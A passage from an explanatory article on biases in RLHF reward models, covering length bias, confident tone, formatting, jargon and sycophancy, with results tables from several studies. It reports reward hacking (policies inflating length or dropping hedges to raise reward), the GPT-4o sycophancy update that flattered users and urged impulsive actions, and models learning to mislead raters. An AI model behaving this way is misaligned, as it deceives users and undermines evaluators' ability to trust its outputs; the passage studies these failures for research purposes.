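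When the researchers raised the weights on four helpfulness items, answers became more helpful but also more harmful. This is partly because they chose prompts from pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF where raters had judged the more helpful answer less safe. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a developer could use the same weights to reduce refusals of harmless requests without making answers less safe.

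Gaebler and colleagues also warn that developers cannot directly control any behaviour the items leave out, and that tuning may exploit these gaps. They selected answers from fixed sets of candidates, so they did not test the reward under full reinforcement learning, where such gaps are more likely to matter.

### When the extra scores are worth having

Collecting separate human scores takes a lot of work. In HelpSteer2, an average of 3.41 raters scored each answer, so a pair of answers required about 34 individual scores, where a simple comparison would have required three or four choices. NVIDIA and its contractor discarded about half of the ratings. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 as they clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and kept the three most similar ratings of each answer. It reached 0.79 when they dropped the answers on which raters still differed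 most. Part of this improvement comes from removing disagreement, including disagreement between people who wanted different things.

Using models instead of people as raters lowers the cost of scoring, and models usually apply the checklists written for individual prompts. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method in which a model scores answers against rules, and a weighted sum of those scores is added to an ordinary helpfulness reward.

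Scoring dimensions separately costs more, but it lets a developer change priorities without collecting new labels. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), for example, uses the HelpSteer2 scores to define many targets for a model instead of one fixed combination. A developer could use the same ratings for a tutor for young children and a reference tool for engineers, with opposite weights on complexity.

Adjusting the weights works only for dimensions that raters have distinguished from each other. A developer can change the weight on verbosity in HelpSteer2 with some confidence about the effect, but cannot use its scores to trade correctness against helpfulness, because the two scores differ on too few answers. A developer can check the weights by recomputing the rankings under several reasonable sets of weights and counting how many pairs of answers change order. In those pairs, the choice of weights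 determines which answer wins, so it deserves the same scrutiny as the wording of the raters' instructions.

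## Whether reward models favour longer answers

A negative weight on verbosity, like the one NVIDIA fitted for HelpSteer2, corrects a length bias only if the reward model has one. If it doesn't, the same weight makes the model favour answers that are too short. Early reward models favoured longer answers, sometimes so strongly that length accounted for most of the reward gained in tuning. Several of the best open reward models of 2026 have the opposite fault in at least one setting, scoring correct mathematics answers lower for being wordy.

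### Length in the labels

How often the longer answer wins is easy to count, but is weak evidence of bias on its own. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted this for three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. Always picking the longer answer matches 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, where people compared answers to general questions. It matches 59.6% in a collection of Stack Exchange answers and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of conversations.

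Of the three datasets, only WebGPT was labelled by people hired to compare answers. The Stack Exchange labels come from users' upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the instruction determined the label. The two larger imbalances therefore arose without any rubric for raters.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, studied which qualities are associated with human preference in long answers. Their dataset has 1.3 million comparisons of answers to questions that need an explanation, drawn from Chatbot Arena, Reddit, Stack Exchange and an earlier research dataset. They used automatic tools to score each answer in a sample of about 5,000 pairs on nine qualities, then fitted a logistic regression to people's choices. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41), and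 conciseness had a smaller positive weight (0.17).

People in this sample therefore tended to choose the more complete answer and, when completeness was equal, the more concise one. But the researchers measured conciseness by lexical density, roughly the share of words that carry content, so a long answer can still count as concise. The nine scores also overlap, so the individual weights can mislead. For example, relevance has a weight of −0.31, though people probably don't dislike relevant answers.

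The researchers also asked three language models to predict which answer people had preferred, and sorted the models' mistakes by length.

| Model rater | Chose the longer answer when people chose the shorter | Chose the shorter answer when people chose the longer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 248 | 171 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 248 | 184 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 232 | 199 |

Jahan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Gemini may prefer long answers and that Llama 4 is nearly balanced, but counts of mistakes alone can't establish this. About 59% of GPT-4o's mistakes favoured the longer answer. A rater that made mistakes at random would produce the same percentage if people had chosen the shorter answer in 59% of the pairs. These models were also acting as raters, so their errors would affect a reward model only if a developer trained it on their labels.

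### Summaries edited to be longer or shorter

Comparing a reward model's preferences with people's on the same pairs of answers gives better evidence, because it shows whether the model favours longer answers more than its raters do. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI paper on training models to summarize Reddit posts.

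The researchers had raters make small edits to improve existing summaries. Other people, who didn't know which version had been edited, then compared each edited summary with the original, and two reward models of different sizes scored both versions. The table shows how often the people and each model preferred the edit.

| Effect of the edit | People | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
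|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |

The reward models agreed with people about edits that added text, but they undervalued edits that removed it by 10 to 13 percentage points. (The main text of the paper gives a slightly larger gap for the larger model, 62.6% against 76.4% for people.) People also preferred the lengthening edits more often, perhaps because it is easier to improve a summary by adding a missing fact than by cutting a word. Human judgments therefore account for part of the difference between the two kinds of edit, and the rest is a bias that the reward models acquired in training.

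In another test, the researchers compared a post's title with the same title written twice, which is longer but adds no information. The smaller reward model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time, but the larger one did so only 58.4% of the time. The larger model predicted human choices better overall, so a more accurate reward model isn't necessarily better at rejecting padding.

The rubric gave raters some reason to prefer fuller summaries. It listed six qualities, and raters were told to give more weight to those near the top. The first was how well the summary represented the post, and the fifth was being "short and to-the-point". A rater who chose a longer summary because it covered more of the post was following these instructions.

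The tuned policy learned to write longer summaries, in a task designed for summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), but length explained only part of its success. After the researchers adjusted for length, people still preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, a drop of about 5 percentage points. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the tuned policy and a model of the same size that had only learned from example summaries.

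### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues found a much larger effect three years later, in models without such a tight length limit. They trained a reward model on each of three datasets and tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against each one.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before tuning, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after tuning, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
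| Correlation between score and length, among answers to the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

To calculate the last row, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token ranges of length, measured how much the average score changed after tuning within each group, and averaged those changes across the groups. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82, nearly all of it because the answers got longer. Among answers of similar length, the score rose by only 0.02.

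The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers were of similar length before and after tuning. The researchers repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty on drift, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the reward gain not due to length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack Exchange and 19.1% on RLCD. Stack Exchange answers started close to the maximum length, so the policy had less room to gain reward by lengthening them.

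This method credits length with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. If a 200-token answer scores higher than a 100-token answer because it explains more, the method counts the difference as an effect of length. The analysis shows that tuning raised scores mainly by making answers longer, but it doesn't show that the extra text was worthless.

The researchers also replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

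reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

The reward is highest when an answer reaches a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. A set of language models simulated human raters and compared the resulting policies with the starting model. The table shows how often each policy won, and includes a method with no further training that generates eight answers and returns the longest.

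| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Tuning with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A length-based formula that did not measure quality did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons (about 100,000 for Stack Exchange). The simulated raters may themselves have favoured longer answers, but this can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, answers from the policy tuned with the formula averaged 118 tokens and won more often than the longest of eight answers, which averaged 141. When the researchers removed the drift penalty, the policy's answers grew to 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%. They suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy could reach the target length only by writing more descriptive answers.

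To find the source of the bias, the researchers balanced the preference data by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack Exchange, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. A policy tuned against the new reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and beat the ordinary tuned policy in 57% of comparisons. In this dataset, the imbalance in the labels was clearly a cause of the longer answers.

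Balancing worked less well on the other two datasets. On WebGPT it removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing. The model may have relied mostly on length before balancing, although balancing also left fewer examples to train on. On RLCD, equalizing the win rates only lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. The correlation leakage described earlier could explain this if some other property of the answers offsets length in the labels.

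Singhal and colleagues also tracked reward models' predictions during training. The predictions remained uncertain for most pairs. Confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, as did most of the confident predictions that were wrong. The models may therefore have learned to favour longer answers in general from a small number of easy pairs in which the longer answer was better.

### Newer reward models can penalize verbosity

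Those results describe reward models from 2020 to 2023. Developers have since built training data specifically to remove the preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one from 2023, OpenAssistant's, which is based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The researchers used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, because a solution can be made much longer without changing its answer. They had a Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, and kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). They then told the same model to rewrite the correct solution with more explanation and context but the same answer. These rewrites averaged 477 words.

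Each reward model scored all three solutions. A model without a length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or verbose. The table shows how often each model did so. The last column gives the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of prompt.

| Reward model | Prefers the concise correct answer | Prefers the verbose correct answer | Change in points | Correlation with length |
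|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.27 |

DeBERTa did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. It reached 83.7% accuracy when the correct solutions were verbose because it scored longer text higher. It would probably have scored verbose incorrect solutions higher too, but the experiment didn't include any. The other four models usually scored the correct solution higher, but did so less often when it was rewritten to be verbose. The accuracy of AllenAI's model fell almost to chance. A policy tuned against that model might learn to leave out useful explanation, and the model would sometimes score a short incorrect solution above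 a long correct one.

The lower scores could also reflect mistakes in the longer solutions, since a model that makes a solution nearly three times as long may add a confusing or false statement, which a reward model would be right to mark down. Long solutions may also be harder to check. To test whether verbosity itself was responsible, Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal representation that separates verbose from concise correct solutions, and removed it. AllenAI's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and its accuracy on concise ones barely changed. Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 71.0% to 81.4%. This suggests that verbosity was the main cause of the lower scores, although the same direction could also capture other side effects of the rewriting.

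All five models' scores correlate positively with answer length on RewardBench 2, including those of the four models that penalized verbosity in mathematics. Both results can be true because the correlation pools answers to different prompts, some of which call for longer answers. Good answers may also be longer on average than bad ones. A developer who looked only at the correlation might add a length penalty to a model that already marks wordy answers down.

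The correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt is more relevant to tuning, because tuning shifts the policy towards the higher-scoring of those answers. With 64 answers to each of 512 varied prompts, Fein and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.10, ignoring sign, across the five models. Singhal and colleagues had found 0.55 to 0.72 in their reward models. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the prompts and policies differ, but the drop is large.

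The mathematics result may not carry over to other subjects. A short solution to a grade-school problem is often enough, while an answer about a medical condition or a legal contract may need several qualifications. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs between length and correctness are harder to measure when nobody can verify the answer.

### When longer answers are better

Longer answers often contain more useful content, and a reward model that ignored it would be less accurate. Much of the evidence against reward models depends on the assumption that extra length adds nothing. People also disagree about how much detail they want, as the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 raters did.

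Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate the value of an answer's content from the sheer amount of it. They divide quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers measure it with conditional entropy, which is higher when the text is harder to predict from the instruction. Repeating a paragraph adds length but almost no information, because the reader can predict every word of the copy.

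The researchers tested the idea by having GPT-4 write and judge the answers. In one experiment, they varied desirability while keeping information mass about the same. Answers repeated three times lost to the originals more often than they won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost, as did biased, illogical and toxic ones. In the other experiment, they asked for concise or detailed answers without otherwise restricting the content. Detailed answers won most often, followed by ordinary answers and then concise ones.

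GPT-4 preferred longer answers when they contained more information, and rejected obvious padding. But a user may not want the additional information. In one of the researchers' examples, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 575 words, while human raters chose a much shorter one. When the researchers replaced the shorter answer with one about as long as the one GPT-4 had preferred, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed.

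Information mass is an imperfect guide to usefulness because unexpected text has high entropy whether or not it helps the user. The formula also adds the two parts, so if it is taken literally, enough information can make up for a false or toxic statement. GPT-4 was the judge in this experiment, so the results don't show how a reward model would score the same answers.

Length can have a large effect on evaluations. When Hu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to give relevant, logical and richly detailed responses, these beat its ordinary answers 70.16% of the time on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers to 805 instructions. The prompt asked for better reasoning as well as more detail, so length isn't the only possible reason. To control for length, the researchers compare answers only with reference answers of similar length. Under this comparison, models tuned with DPO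 still improved over their starting versions, but by less than on ordinary AlpacaEval.

### How a length-controlled win rate works

Finding a reference answer of the right length isn't always possible. A length-controlled win rate instead uses statistics to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Stiennon and colleagues used this method for their summaries. They fitted a logistic regression to human choices with two inputs, the policy that wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. In simplified form, the probability that a policy wins is

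P(win) = σ(a + b × ln(length ratio))

where a is the policy's advantage at equal length and b is the effect of length. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so setting the ratio to 1 removes the second term. The length-controlled win rate is then σ(a).

Suppose a policy writes answers twice as long as its opponent's and wins 60% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a total of 0.41 inside the brackets. If b is 0.5, length contributes 0.5 × ln(2), or about 0.35, which leaves 0.06 for a. The length-controlled win rate is about 51%, so nearly all of the policy's advantage disappears.

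*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar method to comparisons judged by a language model. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model being tested and the difference in length. The test then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions. This raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. However, Arena users may also prefer longer answers, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that the adjustment removed length bias.

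The method needs answers of varied length. In the example above, if every answer is exactly twice as long as the one it is compared with, the data can't separate a from b. An advantage of 0.41 with no length effect fits the data as well as no advantage with a strong length effect. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether each model has produced both long and short answers, and suggests prompting a model for both if it hasn't.

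It also depends on the regression describing the effect of length correctly, a limitation that *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) acknowledges in its length-controlled comparison of summaries. The formula above uses the same b for every policy, but the relationship between length and rating can vary considerably. When Stiennon and colleagues had people rate news summaries on a seven-point scale, an extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher for the larger tuned policy, whose summaries averaged 175 characters, but only 0.14 points higher for the human-written summaries, which averaged 314.

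Developers can still influence the result by changing how much a model writes. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested in its instructions. Some of that range may reflect differences in quality, because an answer can be too short to be useful. The adjustment also treats padding and explanation alike, so if a model wins because its longer answers include a necessary warning, controlling for length may remove credit it deserved.

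### Telling raters to control for length

A developer could instead tell raters how to treat length before they choose. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a project that did this, employing many of the same raters as Stiennon and colleagues. The instructions told raters to judge each summary by how well it used its own length. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, raters were to treat these lengths as the writers' budgets and choose the summary that made better use of its budget.

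The project found that length had an insignificant effect on summary quality, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had needed to adjust for it. This is encouraging, but the two projects differed in more than this instruction. Raters in the later project compared summaries of book passages instead of Reddit posts, and the limits on length were different. One of the raters' three main criteria, coverage, penalized summaries for including unimportant details as well as for omitting important ones. Any of these differences could have weakened the effect of length.

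When Jahan and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions defining their nine qualities, including conciseness and completeness, its accuracy at predicting human choices rose only from 69.4% to 69.8%. They did not measure whether the instructions made GPT-4o choose long answers less often. Hu and colleagues told the model writing the answers to be concise or detailed, but did not change the judge's instructions.

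None of these studies compared two rubrics that differed only in their instructions about length, so they can't show how much an instruction about concision changes the labels, or whether any change carries over to the reward model.

Telling raters to "prefer the shorter answer" would have them reward brevity, and their labels could teach a reward model to penalize useful explanation, as the newer models did in the mathematics test. A length budget would instead have raters set length aside. Its weakness is that someone who needs a quick answer may reasonably prefer a good short one to an excellent long one.

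## Fluency, confidence and formatting

Two answers of the same length can still differ in how they sound and look, and people tend to call all these differences style. Grammatical fluency means correct, readable sentences. A confident tone means stating things without hedging. Visible structure means lists, headings and bold type. Flattery means praising the user or agreeing with the user's opinions.

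To show that one of these qualities raises scores, researchers have to change it while keeping the content the same. They have done this for structure and flattery, with both people and reward models. For confidence, the experiment on reward models changed only the tone, but the one on people also changed some of the content. Fluency is the least tested, because current models rarely make grammatical mistakes. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment by Wu and Aji in which answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers with grammatical mistakes. Bad grammar can therefore lower an answer's rating more than a false statement does, but it is probably too rare to decide many comparisons.

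### Errors that raters miss in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what goes into an overall rating. They took 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them from four language models. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error:

- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's role, for example by offering to make a phone call
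- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how far the overall rating falls when a text contains each type of error. Six of the ten types had an effect. Refusal lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentation lowered it much less. Raters without a rubric therefore penalized needless refusal heavily, the opposite of what one would expect if over-refusal came from people's spontaneous tastes. Grammar errors and harmful content had no measurable effect, but these faults appeared in only about 1% of the texts or fewer.

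The small weight on factual errors could mean that raters didn't mind them or didn't notice them. The regression can't separate these explanations because it counts only the errors that crowdworkers noticed and marked.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added a hidden instruction to each prompt, telling the model to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors and were told to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding answers that refused the request.

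| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the authoritative answers, although the researchers found about twice as many there as in the cautious ones. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about 9% of the authoritative answers that contained a factual error, compared with up to 57% of the cautious answers that did. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors they found, but it seemed to hide repetition.

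The researchers' own counts are rough. If they divided their 300 answers evenly, each style had about 60, and the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% is about seven answers. They also knew what they were testing. The instructions changed more than tone, since cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. That should have led crowdworkers to find fewer errors in the cautious answers, but they found more.

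Evidence that confidence raises overall ratings is weaker. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but this may be because good answers sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta tuned with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. The models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

In the experiment, crowdworkers who had gone through the list of errors then gave overall scores, which in nearly every case tracked the errors more closely than scores from people who never saw the list. A checklist may therefore make raters' overall choices depend more on its criteria. However, the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so a halo effect could explain the closer match. The researchers found direct evidence of a halo effect when they showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different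 prompt. The crowdworkers marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt.

### How reward models treat a hedge

Fein and colleagues took questions with known answers and wrote each answer in two forms that differed only in tone. One began "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Ideally, a reward model that can do the task would score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one.

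All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. Hedging the correct answer also made them less likely to score it above a wrong one, lowering their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A policy tuned against these models would get higher rewards by dropping its hedges, whether or not it knew the answer.

The researchers then used the same method as for verbosity to remove the direction in each model's internal representation that separates hedged from direct answers. The reward models now preferred the direct form when they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly and the hedged form when they had ranked them wrongly. The models therefore contain some information about when they are likely to be wrong, which their general preference for directness had masked.

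Part of that preference may come from human labels, since cautious answers also lose votes in Chatbot Arena. But Fein and colleagues did not trace it to any training data.

### Features that reward models favour and people do not

A reward model that merely copied its raters should prefer a feature about as much as they do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for five features: length, structure, jargon, flattery, and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

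For each feature, the researchers used 100 questions suited to it. The questions for flattery, for example, expressed an opinion. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions instead of using the original, so any other changes GPT-4o tends to make when rewriting would appear in both. Three people and four reward models trained on the Skywork preference dataset judged each pair.

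The reward models tended to prefer answers with more of the five features (average correlation +0.36), while people mildly disliked the features (−0.12). The models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of pairs.

This can happen with jargon even if raters don't like it. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data, when only one answer contained jargon, the label favoured that answer 54.4% of the time. In the experiment, people preferred the version with jargon only about 21% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time. Answers that use technical vocabulary often also show technical knowledge, so labels that favour the better-informed answer can also raise the score for jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits both sets of figures.

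Structure and flattery are exceptions to the average. Reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. In the training sample, a structured answer beat an unstructured one 65.5% of the time, so this preference could come directly from raters. Reward models preferred the flattering version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time.

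The experiment gives good reason not to blame raters for every bias in a reward model, but they may still be responsible for some. The people who judged the pairs had not labelled the training data, and for vagueness the judges were the researchers. The researchers also point out that changing one feature at a time makes it conspicuous. A rater who rejects obvious jargon may still be impressed by it in an answer that differs in many other ways. Skywork also combines several datasets, including one that its developers built to counteract known biases, so its labels don't simply record what people like.

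### Repairing the reward model with altered answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove each preference with new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original choice, so in each new pair the better answer lacked the feature and the worse one had it. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature and trained the reward models further on them. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

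On average, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often the models and people preferred a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The next table gives the changes for each feature in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in how often the reward models prefer it | Change in disagreement with people |
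|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The repair clearly brought the reward models closer to human preferences on vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, the confidence intervals include zero, so the models may not have improved. The average score on RewardBench stayed about the same.

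The new pairs always put the feature in the worse answer, so they teach the reward model to avoid the feature rather than ignore it. This helps if the model started with too strong a preference for the feature. But the model's preference for structure started close to people's, and its preference for flattery started slightly below theirs. Training against these features moved the model away from people's preferences, although the changes are small enough to be chance. Developers using this method should first measure how often people prefer the feature when nothing else changes.

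The researchers also combined the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness in one training run. The share of comparisons in which the reward models preferred jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to people's 20.9%. The share in which they preferred the longer answer fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above people's 33.7%. The average RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

### Lists, bold type and a few hundred pairs

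Formatting is easier to isolate than tone, because researchers can delete it and keep every word. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues took answers with one kind of formatting, removed it, and asked several judges to compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each kind of formatting and counted a tie as half a win. If a judge were indifferent to formatting, the formatted version would have a 50% win rate.

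| Judge | Bold type | Lists | Emoji | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX, an ordinary reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias, which is FsfairX after training against other biases | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

ArmoRM scores several qualities separately, but it still strongly preferred bold type, although it was nearly neutral on lists. The training that turned FsfairX into OffsetBias was meant to remove other biases. It weakened the preference for bold type but strengthened the one for lists.

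Scoring answers against a rubric may reduce GPT-4's preference for bold type. For the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 gave a single overall verdict, and bold type appeared in 42.8% of the answers it preferred and 16.8% of those it rejected. For UltraFeedback, it scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average was preferred. Bold type appeared in 3.2% of those preferred answers and 2.6% of the rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that naming specific qualities drew attention away from formatting. But the two datasets contain different answers, which could also explain the gap, and the pattern doesn't hold for lists. In both datasets, preferred answers were about 1.24 times as likely as rejected ones to contain a list.

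The researchers next measured how little data it takes to create a bias. They removed every pair containing bold type or lists from a filtered version of UltraFeedback, then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version of an answer beat the same answer without formatting. Without any added pairs, the trained reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the dataset raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7%, a few hundred pairs, raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

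So few pairs can have such a large effect because the rest of the data contain no lists, and therefore no conflicting evidence about how much a list is worth. The added pairs differ only in formatting, so the model can reduce its training loss on them only by rewarding formatting. In an ordinary dataset, where lists appear in both good and bad answers, a few hundred such pairs would probably have less influence. Developers should still be wary of rare features, because a reward model may learn about them from only a handful of careless labels.

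Tuning amplified these preferences. Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. Llama already used lists and bold type often, and it used both more after training with any of the four reward models, including the one trained without any formatted answers.

A second test started from a version of Llama that used less formatting. Some runs used training answers that were all collected at the start, while in others the policy wrote new answers as it changed. With a reward model biased towards both bold type and lists, formatting increased much more in the runs with new answers. One round on 20,000 prompts increased it about as much as training on 60,000 prompts with answers collected at the start, and later rounds increased it further. As the policy produces more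 formatted answers, the reward model has more of them to select.

Deleting the formatted answers from the training data is a poor remedy, because it removed 57% of the pairs and the resulting reward model did worse on all four parts of RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict the labels from the sum of two outputs. A penalty kept the first output from correlating with the amount of formatting and encouraged the second to correlate with it. They then used only the first output to score answers. The preference for bold type fell from 89.0% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little or no loss on RewardBench. Bold type is rare, so they had to group the pairs that contained it, because otherwise many training batches had no bold text to measure.

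A reward model like this neither rewards nor penalizes formatting in general. That works when a list adds nothing, but numbered steps may be more useful to someone who asks for assembly instructions, and people preferred structured answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

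OpenAI singled out a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that this signal and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI presents this as an early assessment, and neither account describes a test in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal.

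Users who click a thumbs-up aren't following a rubric. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, but the rule didn't affect what users clicked. The episode is therefore poor evidence that instructions to raters encourage flattery. It fits better with the weighting problem described earlier, in which adding a new score to a combined reward reduces the influence of the others.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. The trial measured approval much as the new reward did, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems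 as grounds for blocking a release.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from users produces more sycophantic reward models than labels from independent hired raters, but they have not tested this. They reason that a rater may choose an agreeable answer because it feels supportive, or because the rater shares the user's mistaken belief. The second reason should be more common when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as ChatGPT users do. They cite an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, which found a correlation between an answer matching the user's beliefs and people preferring it, even after accounting for truthfulness.

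Developers can measure a preference for agreement only in pairs where one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. They could collect such pairs on questions with known answers and count how often the correction is preferred.

### When raters cannot check what is correct

Telling raters to judge correctness would seem to protect against wrong answers that are confident, well formatted or flattering. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested raters under nearly ideal instructions, asking them only whether an answer was correct and paying them more for right judgments.

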